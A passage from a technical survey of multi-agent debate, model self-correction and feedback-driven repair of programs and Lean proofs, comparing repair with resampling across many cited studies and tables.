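Newer models may have the opposite problem and hardly change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 survey questions about political and social issues. The agents ran on three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The questions have no correct answers, so the experiment measures how often agents change position, not how accurate they are.

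Qian told agents to use a friendly, neutral or hostile tone in each reply. The tone had a large effect on what agents said but little effect on which option they chose. Depending on the group, agents strongly agreed with 71% to 96% of the messages they answered in a friendly tone, and with 10% to 19% of those they answered in a hostile one. In 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, an agent's final option was the same as its first. Qian also secretly told some agents to oppose the central point of the message they were answering. The agents who received these objections changed their option 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary discussions.

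Discussion may add little partly because a model sticks to an answer once it has stated it. Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option an average probability of 45.9% when the prompt contained only the question, and 93.0% when the prompt also contained its own answer. But Qian measured these probabilities with reasoning turned off, whereas the agents had reasoned before choosing, so the true increase may be smaller.

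When an agent strongly agreed with a peer's objection, it switched options in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the group, although there were only 55 such replies in total. In one example, an agent switched because its peer pointed out that it had overlooked how people would ordinarily read the survey question. Qian argues that such oversights are rare when every agent has the same prompt and much the same knowledge. He therefore recommends giving agents different information or tools, but did not test this.

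### When each agent knows something different

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test in which agents do have different information, using "hidden profile" tasks that psychologists developed to study human groups. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each knows one different strength of candidate B. Each agent knows three points for A and one for B, but together they know four for B. A vote without discussion would pick A. To pick B, each agent has to share the strength only it knows, and the others have to take it seriously even though they all lean towards A.

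Anthropic ran 400 such discussions for each of several Claude models, with four agents choosing between two options in areas such as hiring and investment. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

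The tasks are built so that agents start out favouring the wrong option, so a vote without discussion would presumably have scored even lower than these low scores. The Mythos 5 result shows that discussion can add a lot when agents have information that the others lack. But if all the facts fit into one prompt, giving them to a single agent is more accurate and almost certainly cheaper.

Making agents more willing to believe one another's unconfirmed reports would help on the hidden-profile tasks but hurt when a source lies. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could identify the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy on route choices fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near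 85%.

### More varied starting answers and calibrated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, started from Choi and colleagues' counting model and changed two things. One was the debate's starting answers. They sampled ten answers and kept five that included as many different answers as possible, instead of using the first five.

Suppose seven of the ten answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 18. Five answers drawn at random would include the 18 half the time, but the selected five always include it. This selection raised the share of debates that started with at least one right answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

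However, selecting varied starting answers hides how common each answer was. In the example, 12 falls from seven of the ten answers to at most three of the five selected, which discards useful evidence if 12 is right. This may be why the method did worse than a simple vote on the full MMLU test, scoring 74.3% against 76.4% with Qwen. The gap was similar with Llama. On most of the other tests, varied starting answers beat the vote.

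The other change was to have agents state their confidence, from 0 to 10, with each answer. Unless a model has been trained to state its confidence accurately, the number is of little use. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen agents stated an average confidence of 99.1 out of 100 when their first answer was right and 97.6 when it was wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, to train the agents to answer correctly and state their confidence accurately.

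Ignoring scaling factors, an agent that states a probability $w$ of being right receives a reward of $\log w$ if it is right and $\log(1-w)$ if it is wrong. An agent that is right 60% of the time averages −0.67 by stating 0.6 and −0.98 by stating 0.9, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its average reward. The agents were trained within debates, so they could also learn how much weight to give one another's confidence. If confident answers are more often right and agents give them more weight, the average belief in the right answer rises with each round and the martingale result no longer applies.

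The table shows average accuracy over six tests, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Vote over five answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate with varied starting answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Both changes improved debate considerably, but the vote it was compared with used only five answers. A five-round debate among five agents generates 25, or 30 with the extra starting answers. Debate with varied starting answers beat the vote by about a point at most, and a vote over 30 answers might well have closed that gap.

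Training agents' confidence gave larger gains, but this result compares a trained model that debates with an untrained one that votes. As a control, Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence. With varied starting answers, these agents averaged 74.0% for Qwen and 70.0% for Llama, so the confidence reward seems to add about two points for Qwen and one for Llama. A vote over answers from the trained model would show whether the debate is still needed.

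### Asking for evidence instead of victory or agreement

Discussion may also add little because of the goals that prompts give agents. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, analysed debate as a game. If each side's only aim is to convince a judge, the judge has reason to ignore both sides, and debaters whom the judge ignores gain nothing by being honest. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Other outcomes are possible, and other researchers have found competitive debates that do inform the judge, but competition alone can't guarantee this. Agents that aim for agreement, on the other hand, may drop objections that would have changed the decision.

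Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative form of debate called ColMAD. In their theory, each agent's reward is the amount by which its message reduces uncertainty about the right answer. The actual system uses prompts instead of training agents on this reward. If two agents give different answers, the system prompts them to supply missing evidence, look for flaws in their own claims, accept the other's correct points and state their confidence. The software checks that quotations match the source text exactly, and a judge then decides. Chen and colleagues prove that collaborative debate can do no worse than the other two kinds, but the proof assumes an ideal judge and agents that pursue the reward, so it doesn't show how well the prompts work.

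Their main experiment had pairs of models look for errors in responses written by GPT-4, and the first model in each pair also acted as the judge. The scores are F2 averages over ten runs. F2 combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, and gives more weight to the first.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive debate | Consensus debate | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
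| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

ColMAD beat the better model by 2.1 to 2.6 points in three of the four rows. In the fourth, GPT-4o-mini did 1.5 points worse with the much weaker Mistral Small than it did alone. The protocol clearly matters, since competitive debate was far worse than a single model in every row. But most of ColMAD's advantage is over competitive debate, and it led consensus debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points.

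A program can also score well on F2 without distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. If half the responses contained errors, a program that flagged every response would score 83.3%. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, the first pair scored 76.3% with ColMAD in a single run, compared with 74.9% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues matched budgets. At about 14,700 tokens per response, ColMAD beat a vote over 14 answers from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama alone. A vote over answers from both models together levelled off at an F2 of about 82 by 28 calls. ColMAD averaged 83.5 over the ten runs and scored 86.3 in a single run at temperature zero, so it led the combined vote by about 1.5 to 4 points. This is the best evidence here that discussion improves results at a matched budget. The two models were about equally good and often made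 different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's.

The gain did not carry over reliably to maths. With 16 calls per problem, ColMAD scored 90.6% on GSM8K using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while Qwen alone scored 90.8%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, ColMAD solved six with 16 calls and three with four or eight, while Qwen alone solved four at each number of calls.

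## How does execution feedback over several turns work?

Agents in a debate can check an answer only by reasoning about it. If the answer is a program, a system can also run it and let the model use the result to revise it. That result doesn't depend on how convincing the program looks.

### Why an outside signal matters

A model can also revise its answer without any feedback. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by using three prompts in turn to have a model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again in light of the review. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only about a point on GSM8K, but on CommonsenseQA it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

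Earlier studies had reported large gains from similar prompts, but Huang and colleagues pointed out that those systems used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When the researchers did the same, GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose to 89.7%. Random guessing would produce nearly the same score, because each question has only five options. A model that replaced its wrong answers with random guesses among the other four, never repeating one, would fix half its errors in two rounds and score 87.9%.

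Newer reasoning models already check their work while thinking. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight of them on five maths tests and marked the point where each chain of thought first reached an answer. The text after that point took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Over 90% of the later checks confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong.

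Asking for a separate revision can still lower accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models, including some trained for reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH,$$

where $A$ is the initial accuracy, $R$ is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $H$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fixed 48.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones. It started at 79.5% and gained 6.5 points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 95% would lose 1.6 points, because it has so few wrong answers left to fix.

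Revision works better when the model can easily check its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding such values can be hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. A second call to the model raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy from 60.7% to 82.9%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, that share reached 13.25%. Running a program provides a similar check on tasks where the model can't reliably check its own answer.

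### The loop, step by step

The basic loop uses visible tests, whose results the model may see while it works, and hidden tests, which the system keeps for scoring.

1. Give the model the task and ask for a program.
2. Run the program on the visible tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do any damage.
3. Stop if the program passes all the visible tests or the model has used its last attempt.
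4. Otherwise, give the model the task, its program and the feedback, and ask for a revised program. Go back to step 2.
5. Score the final program on the hidden tests.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, writes step 4 as

$$c_i = M(p, c_{i-1}, e_{i-1}),$$

where $M$ is the model, $p$ is the problem, and $c_{i-1}$ and $e_{i-1}$ are the previous program and its error. In this version, the model sees only its latest failure. Other systems keep a longer history.

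Suppose the task is: "Write `mean_positive(nums)`, which returns the average of the positive numbers in a list, or 0 if there are none." In the first turn, the model reads only this sentence and writes:

```python
def mean_positive(nums):
    pos = [n for n in nums if n > 0]
    return sum(pos) / len(pos)
```

The program passes the first visible test, `mean_positive([2, -1, 4]) == 3`, but crashes on the second. In the second turn, the model reads the task, the program above and this report:

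```text
Failed test: mean_positive([]) == 0
Line 3: return sum(pos) / len(pos)
ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
```

It adds a check for an empty list:

```python
def mean_positive(nums):
    if not nums:
        return 0
    pos = [n for n in nums if n > 0]
    return sum(pos) / len(pos)
```

The second test now passes, but the third fails. In the third turn, the model reads the task, the new program and a new report:

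```text
Failed test: mean_positive([-5]) == 0
Line 5: return sum(pos) / len(pos)
ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
```

This list isn't empty, but it has no positive numbers. The model moves the check:

```python
def mean_positive(nums):
    pos = [n for n in nums if n > 0]
    if not pos:
        return 0
    return sum(pos) / len(pos)
```

All three visible tests pass, so the loop stops. Without the third visible test, the loop would have stopped one turn earlier with a faulty program, and only a hidden test could have exposed the fault.

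Arimbur ran a loop like this with seven models. For four of them, the table shows the percentage of 257 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark that the model had solved after each attempt.

| Model | 1 attempt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.8 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
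| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first revision. However, Arimbur used the same tests for feedback and scoring, so the later scores measure how often a model could pass tests it had already failed. Arimbur also used a single attempt as the baseline, so it is unclear whether five independent attempts would have done as well.

Models repaired about 77% of name errors, where the program uses a variable or function that doesn't exist, but only about 45% of assertion errors, where it runs and gives a wrong result. A name error usually points to the faulty line, while a wrong result could come from anywhere in the program.

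*ATLAS* (2026) reports a similar levelling off in a system that turns compiled programs back into the intermediate code used by compilers. The share of outputs that ran correctly rose from 56.9% without feedback to 94.5% after five rounds of feedback and 95.0% after seven.

### What the feedback contains

The same failure can produce very different feedback, as the table shows for the second version of `mean_positive`, which fails on `[-5]`. An execution trace records each variable's value as the program ran.

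| Feedback | What the model reads | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The program is wrong. | Which inputs fail, and why |
| Error message | Division by zero on line 5. | Which inputs leave `pos` empty |
| Failing input | For `[-5]`, expected 0, got a division error. | Why the check didn't catch this input |
| Execution trace | `nums` is `[-5]`, the check on line 2 is false, `pos` is `[]`. | How to change the check |
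| Written diagnosis | The check should look at `pos`, not `nums`. | How to write the change |

A diagnosis leaves the model the least work to do in fixing the program, but it may be wrong because it usually comes from a language model. An execution trace is reliable, but it can be thousands of lines long for a long program.

### Self-Debug and Reflexion

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of feedback in an early form of the loop. Its method, Self-Debug, can also ask the model to explain its program line by line before revising it. Programmers call this rubber duck debugging. The method needs no training, only a few worked examples in the prompt. It allowed up to ten turns, but most successful repairs took three or fewer.

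The table gives the percentage of problems solved. On MBPP, the model saw one test per problem, and the score depended on that test and two hidden ones. On TransCoder, where the task is to translate C++ to Python, the model saw all ten tests.

| Feedback | MBPP, GPT-3.5 | MBPP, GPT-4 | TransCoder, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first program only | 67.6 | 72.8 | 77.3 |
| Model's own verdict, without running tests | 68.2 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
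| Pass or fail from tests | 70.8 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| Test results | 72.2 | 80.6 | 88.8 |
| Test results and explanation | 74.2 | 80.4 | 90.4 |
| Test results and trace | 72.8 | 80.2 | 89.5 |

On MBPP, GPT-4 got most of its improvement from being told only whether its code passed or failed. On TransCoder, that feedback added 3.6 points, and the detailed results added another 7.9. Explanations and traces changed GPT-4's MBPP score by only one or two problems out of 500. Chen and colleagues had the model write the traces by working through the code itself, so these results don't show how much a trace from actually running the code would help.

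*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a written diagnosis that carries over to the next attempt. An actor model attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, another model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. For programming, the next prompt contains the previous program, the test results and the latest reflection. For other tasks, the system keeps up to three reflections.

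In one household simulation, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug, went to the wrong desk and failed to turn on the lamp. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. Its second attempt succeeded.

Shinn and colleagues tested both parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of them with one attempt at each, and Reflexion solved 68%. With tests but no reflections, Reflexion solved 60%, so the reflections seem to have been necessary. With reflections but no tests, it solved only 52%, because there was nothing to show when a program was already correct, and the model went on to break it. The 68% and 52% results each differ from the single attempt by four problems. The model also wrote the tests itself, which can cause other failures.

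Reflexion's gains on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, warrant more caution because the system compared each answer with the correct one to decide whether to try again. Huang and colleagues criticised this practice.

### Database queries and tool calls

A database query can run without an error and still be wrong. In one worked example from Self-Debug's prompts, the task is to find customers who have had both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The first query selects orders with either status, so it returns too many customers. The second selects single orders with both statuses, and returns an empty table because no order can have two. The third finds the customers for each status separately and keeps those in both groups. The database never reports an error, so the model has to compare what each query does with the question.

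Explaining its SQL queries raised the score of Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, from 81.3% to 84.1% on Spider, a benchmark that gives the model no tests to use. GPT-4 gained only 0.4 points.

Models that use tools also get feedback from the software behind each tool, which refuses calls in the wrong format. Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026), in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, recorded 14,008 refused calls over 8,199 runs of a database agent, nearly all with open models small enough to run on a laptop. In about three quarters of the failed runs they analysed, the model failed after it had already used at least one tool.

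In one case, the tool required an SQL statement, a rationale and a list of evidence. The model supplied all three, but it put the statement in the field for the type of change, called the rationale "reason", and sent one piece of evidence by itself instead of in a list. The tool refused the call and listed three missing fields. The model made the same mistakes in four calls. The refusal was accurate, but it didn't show that the values were already in the call under the wrong names.

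Another refusal was misleading because it contained an instruction to remove a field from one tool call but omitted the fact that a related tool required the same field.

Bozoğlan and colleagues reworded that refusal so that it pointed to the right tool. Their other four changes made the server more tolerant, for example by accepting an obvious misnaming or treating a single item as a list. The table shows successful runs out of 30 before and after all five changes, for four of the six models they retested.

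| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| granite4.2:3b | 21 | 28 |
| mistral-nemo:12b | 18 | 26 |
| llama3.1:8b | 10 | 24 |
| cogito:8b | 0 | 21 |

The models and prompts stayed the same, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit. Bozoğlan and colleagues retested tasks on which these models had done badly, so some scores would probably have risen anyway. They also made the changes together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording. Clear refusals may help small models recover, but the evidence here mostly supports accepting harmless mistakes instead of refusing them.

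Small models may also repeat a failed call because its text is still in their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and compared the probabilities they gave to four possible calls. The probability of the call that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the model had read the call and its error. Most of this rise remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error, so the call's presence was the main cause. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

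### Formal proofs

The loop also works for mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. The checker accepts only proofs that establish the stated theorem, so hidden tests are unnecessary. When a proof fails, Lean can return an error message, the line where the error occurred and the goal state, which lists the available facts and what remains to be proved. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) pairs this information with written diagnoses and corrected proofs to train models.

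More feedback isn't always better, because an early mistake can trigger dozens of later errors. *Sage* (2026), a system that translates mathematical statements into Lean, therefore returns only the first five errors and tells the model to fix the first one. It also keeps a list of failed attempts so that the model doesn't alternate between the same two fixes.

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write proofs and revise them using Lean's error messages. They tested it on the 244 problems in the MiniF2F test set, which come mostly from school competitions. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem and could revise its proof several times in each attempt.

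| Revisions allowed per attempt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 88.1% |
| Up to 2 | 90.4% |
| Up to 5, with a longer context | 92.7% |

With five revisions, the model solved about 11 more problems than with none, but each attempt could contain six proofs instead of one. Without revisions, the model reached 92.2% with 8,192 attempts. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 university competition problems, two revisions raised the number solved from 43 to 57. When Lin and colleagues removed the error messages but still asked for revisions, accuracy on MiniF2F dropped significantly, so the gain didn't come only from having more attempts.

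*OProver* (2026) tested another prover that works over several turns, varying the maximum number of rounds in each chain of revisions while keeping the total number of attempts fixed. On most benchmarks, results improved up to 16 rounds. On PutnamBench they peaked at around eight, probably because longer chains left too few fresh starts on hard problems.

In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) separated the effect of the error message from the effect of the failed proof. They took one failed proof for each of 167 difficult problems and gave Qwen3.6-27B four new attempts under several prompts.

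| What the prompt included | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A notice that an earlier proof had failed | 33 |
| The notice and the failed proof | 18 |
| The notice, the failed proof and its error | 40 |
| The notice, the failed proof and an error from another problem | 26 or 27 |

Showing Qwen the failed proof alone made it do worse, often because it copied the proof. Adding the error message for that proof more than reversed the loss, and a message from another problem helped much less, so the content of the message mattered. But most of the benefit came from 50 problems where the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean. On those, the correct message raised the number solved from 8 to 25, compared with a rise from 10 to 15 on the other 117. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised prover tested on 137 of the problems, didn't benefit from the message, solving 14 without it and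 12 with it. Even with the message, Qwen solved 40 problems in total, compared with 45 when the prompt asked for a correct proof and didn't mention an earlier attempt.

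## Is it better to repair a failed program or to start again?

When a program fails, a system can ask the model to revise it (self-repair) or discard it and generate a new one from the original prompt (resampling). Resampling did slightly better in Li and Li's Lean experiment. Many of the other gains from repair were measured against a single attempt, so they can't show whether repair is better than resampling.

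### Five new programs or two repairs

A repair usually uses more tokens than a new program, because the model has to read the old code and the feedback, and often writes a diagnosis first. Suppose the limit is 2,000 tokens, a new program takes 400 and a repair takes 1,000. If each new program has a 30% chance of being right and each repair has a 40% chance, five new programs solve the problem with probability $1-0.7^5$, or 83%, and two repairs with probability $1-0.6^2$, or 64%. Starting again is better in this case, even though each repair is more likely to work. On a harder problem, where a new program works 5% of the time and a repair 20%, repair is better, with a 36% chance of success compared with 23%.

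If $p$ is the success rate of a new program, a repair at these prices breaks even when its own success rate is

$$r = 1-(1-p)^{2.5}.$$

That is 59% when $p$ is 30%, but only 12% when $p$ is 5%.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely true across a whole test. Suppose the 30% is an average of 55% on easy problems and 5% on hard ones, in equal numbers. Five new programs then solve 60% of the problems instead of 83%. Most of the problems left after one failure are hard, so the second program works only 21% of the time. Repairs of the same program can also fail together, for example when it uses the wrong algorithm.

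### The first comparisons at equal budgets

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repair with resampling under the same limit on the number of programs. Their repair system wrote several first drafts, then repairs for each one that failed. For example, they compared a repair system that could write up to 20 programs in total with 20 independent programs from the same model. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, and 300 harder puzzles from a collection called APPS.

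Whether repair beat resampling depended on how the system divided its budget between drafts and repairs. On APPS, GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did by resampling when it wrote ten drafts and one repair of each. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it solved only 0.97 times as many. More drafts make it more likely that one of them is close enough to correct for a repair to work. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of drafts. The pattern was similar when Olausson and colleagues measured the budget in generated tokens instead of programs.

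"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" traced much of the difficulty of repairing programs to diagnosing what was wrong with them. Code Llama's repairs on HumanEval worked 9.1% of the time when it explained its own mistakes and 39.3% when GPT-4 explained them. GPT-4 had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its repairs of 40 failed programs worked 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with explanations from human programmers. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. These results don't show that it's a good idea to use a stronger model for diagnosis, since that model could simply write the program itself.

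*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on competition problems from the CodeContests benchmark. Each method could generate up to three programs and submit one for scoring on hidden tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
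| Three independent programs | 27.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| The same, with reasoning prompts | 29.0 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Up to three turns of repair | 23.1 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| The same, with reasoning prompts | 31.5 | 31.5 | 40.1 |

Plain repair lowered GPT-4o's score but raised the scores of the two Llama models by two or three points. The best method added extra reasoning only after a failure, although the budget didn't include the tokens this reasoning used. The table may also understate how well resampling works, because Zheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, at which independent programs tend to be alike. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama 3.1 70B scored 24.1% with either plain repair or plain resampling.

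When Llama 3.1 70B could write 100 programs and submit ten, it did best with at most three turns per chain. More detailed feedback made each program more similar to the one before it. This similarity helps when the program has a small bug, but not when the approach is wrong. For most models, simpler feedback worked best.

### Newer models and the case for repair

By 2026, models seemed to have become better at repair. With up to four repairs, the seven models Arimbur tested gained 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. Across both tests, the first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the gain. Models repaired about 63% of assertion errors on MBPP, which has shorter problems, compared with 45% on HumanEval.

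For four of the models, Arimbur also compared five attempts with repair against five independent programs on HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the total tokens.

| Model | Repair | Tokens | Resampling | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 195,000 | 79.9 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 112,000 | 90.9 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 155,000 | 86.0 | 255,000 |
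| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 102,000 | 92.7 | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than starting again and becomes more competitive as models improve. The accuracy differences are small, at four problems for Llama 3.3 70B and six for Scout.

Repair probably used fewer tokens because it stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas resampling seems to have drawn all five programs for every problem. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair wrote 236 programs at about 475 tokens each, while resampling wrote 820 at about 280 each. If resampling had also stopped at the first success and needed about as many programs as repair did, it would have used roughly 66,000 tokens, compared with repair's 112,000.

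A better prompt may strengthen the case for repair. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to work out the cause of the error step by step, two repairs raised its score by 12.2 points to 96.3%, compared with a gain of 6.7 points with the standard prompt. Resampling with five programs scored lower than 96.3%. But the model's first-attempt score varied between runs, from 81.1% to 84.1%, so part of the difference may be noise.

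Repair has a clearer advantage when nearly every new program would make the same mistake. In a small test on 50 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none on the first attempt and eight after repair. Arimbur attributes the initial failures partly to the way these problems require programs to read input and print output. An error message can reveal such a mistake, while a program written from scratch would probably repeat it.

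### A placebo for feedback

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested feedback against a placebo. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and could retry each failed task up to eight times. The retries differed only in what Verma added to the original prompt. For the placebo, he added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong.

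| What Verma added | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Nothing (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request for reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Showing the 1.5B model its failed program lowered its accuracy by 6.1 points, and adding the test output did not recover any of that loss. The test output raised accuracy by 2.6 points for the 3B model and 0.8 for the 7B model, both within the noise. For the 7B model, all four kinds of retry were about equally accurate.

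Resampling also generated the fewest tokens. For the 1.5B model, the whole test took 63,000 output tokens with resampling, 129,000 with test output and 345,000 with reflection. The gap between resampling and test output was much smaller for the 7B model, which generated 49,000 tokens with resampling and 55,000 with test output. These counts exclude input tokens, which would add to the total for repair.

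Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it instead of looking for another approach. When the prompt included the failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding two correct programs for other tasks made no significant difference.

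Verma repeated the test with two DeepSeek-Coder models and a higher-precision version of the smallest Qwen. Across the six set-ups, the accuracy of the first attempt predicted how much harm the failed program did, with a correlation of 0.96. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B started at 20.1% and lost 13.8 points, while Qwen 7B started at 70.9% and lost 1.9. Verma takes this to mean that anchoring to a bad program reduces accuracy more than anchoring to one that is nearly right.

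Some of this correlation exists only because weak models have more failures to retry. Of every 100 tasks they failed at first, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen 3B each solved about 17 fewer on the retry when shown the failed program, even though Qwen 3B's first attempts were three times as accurate. Qwen 7B solved about 7 fewer. So the harm does seem to be smaller in the best of these models, but it shrinks much less smoothly than the correlation suggests.

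### How much do the two studies disagree?

Arimbur calls repair universally effective, while Verma advises developers of small-model agents to retry instead of repairing. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Verma's models also gained 10 to 14 points from repair with test output when the baseline was a single attempt. For models of similar size in the two studies, resampling did at least as well as repair. It solved five more of the 164 problems with Arimbur's 8B model and scored one point higher with Verma's 7B model.

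Arimbur's results differ from Verma's only on larger models, which Verma didn't test. Arimbur's three larger models did as well or slightly better with repair, but Arimbur used a temperature of 0 for repairs and 0.8 for new programs, while Verma used 0.8 for all retries. It's hard to say which method this favoured. A temperature of 0 can make each program slightly more reliable, but it also makes a repair loop more likely to get stuck. A much better test would repeat Arimbur's comparison with the same temperature for both methods, on problems that leave large models more room to improve.

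Resampling needs some randomness to work. Gumaan found that 31% of a small-model agent's failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Under greedy decoding, clearing the failed action from the prompt made things worse, because the agent then repeated it.

Test output may still be useful to small models. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each method could generate four more programs per case, and a solution had to pass both visible and hidden tests.

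| What the prompt added | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program | 8 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program and facts from the tests | 26 |

Here the test results made up for the harm done by the failed program, much as the correct error message did in Li and Li's experiment. But repair only matched resampling, which has a shorter prompt. Real facts also helped more than generic advice in the first sample but less in a small second one, so their advantage may not be reliable.

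Results can differ when someone else wrote the faulty program. *The Art of Repair* (2025) tested three open models on fixing bugs in existing code and found that they did better when they generated patches over several rounds than all at once. The advantage was larger on complex benchmarks. In this task, a model has to keep most of the program, so a tendency to make small edits is less of a problem.

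### Keeping the advice and discarding the program

A system can tell the model something about a failure without showing it everything. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm. After a failure, the model received short advice from a fixed list, such as to grasp an object at its centre or to lift it after grasping, and wrote a new program without seeing the old one. The table shows how many of 252 failures each method recovered within five retries.

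| Retry method | Recovered |
|---|---|
| New program, no advice | 68.3% |
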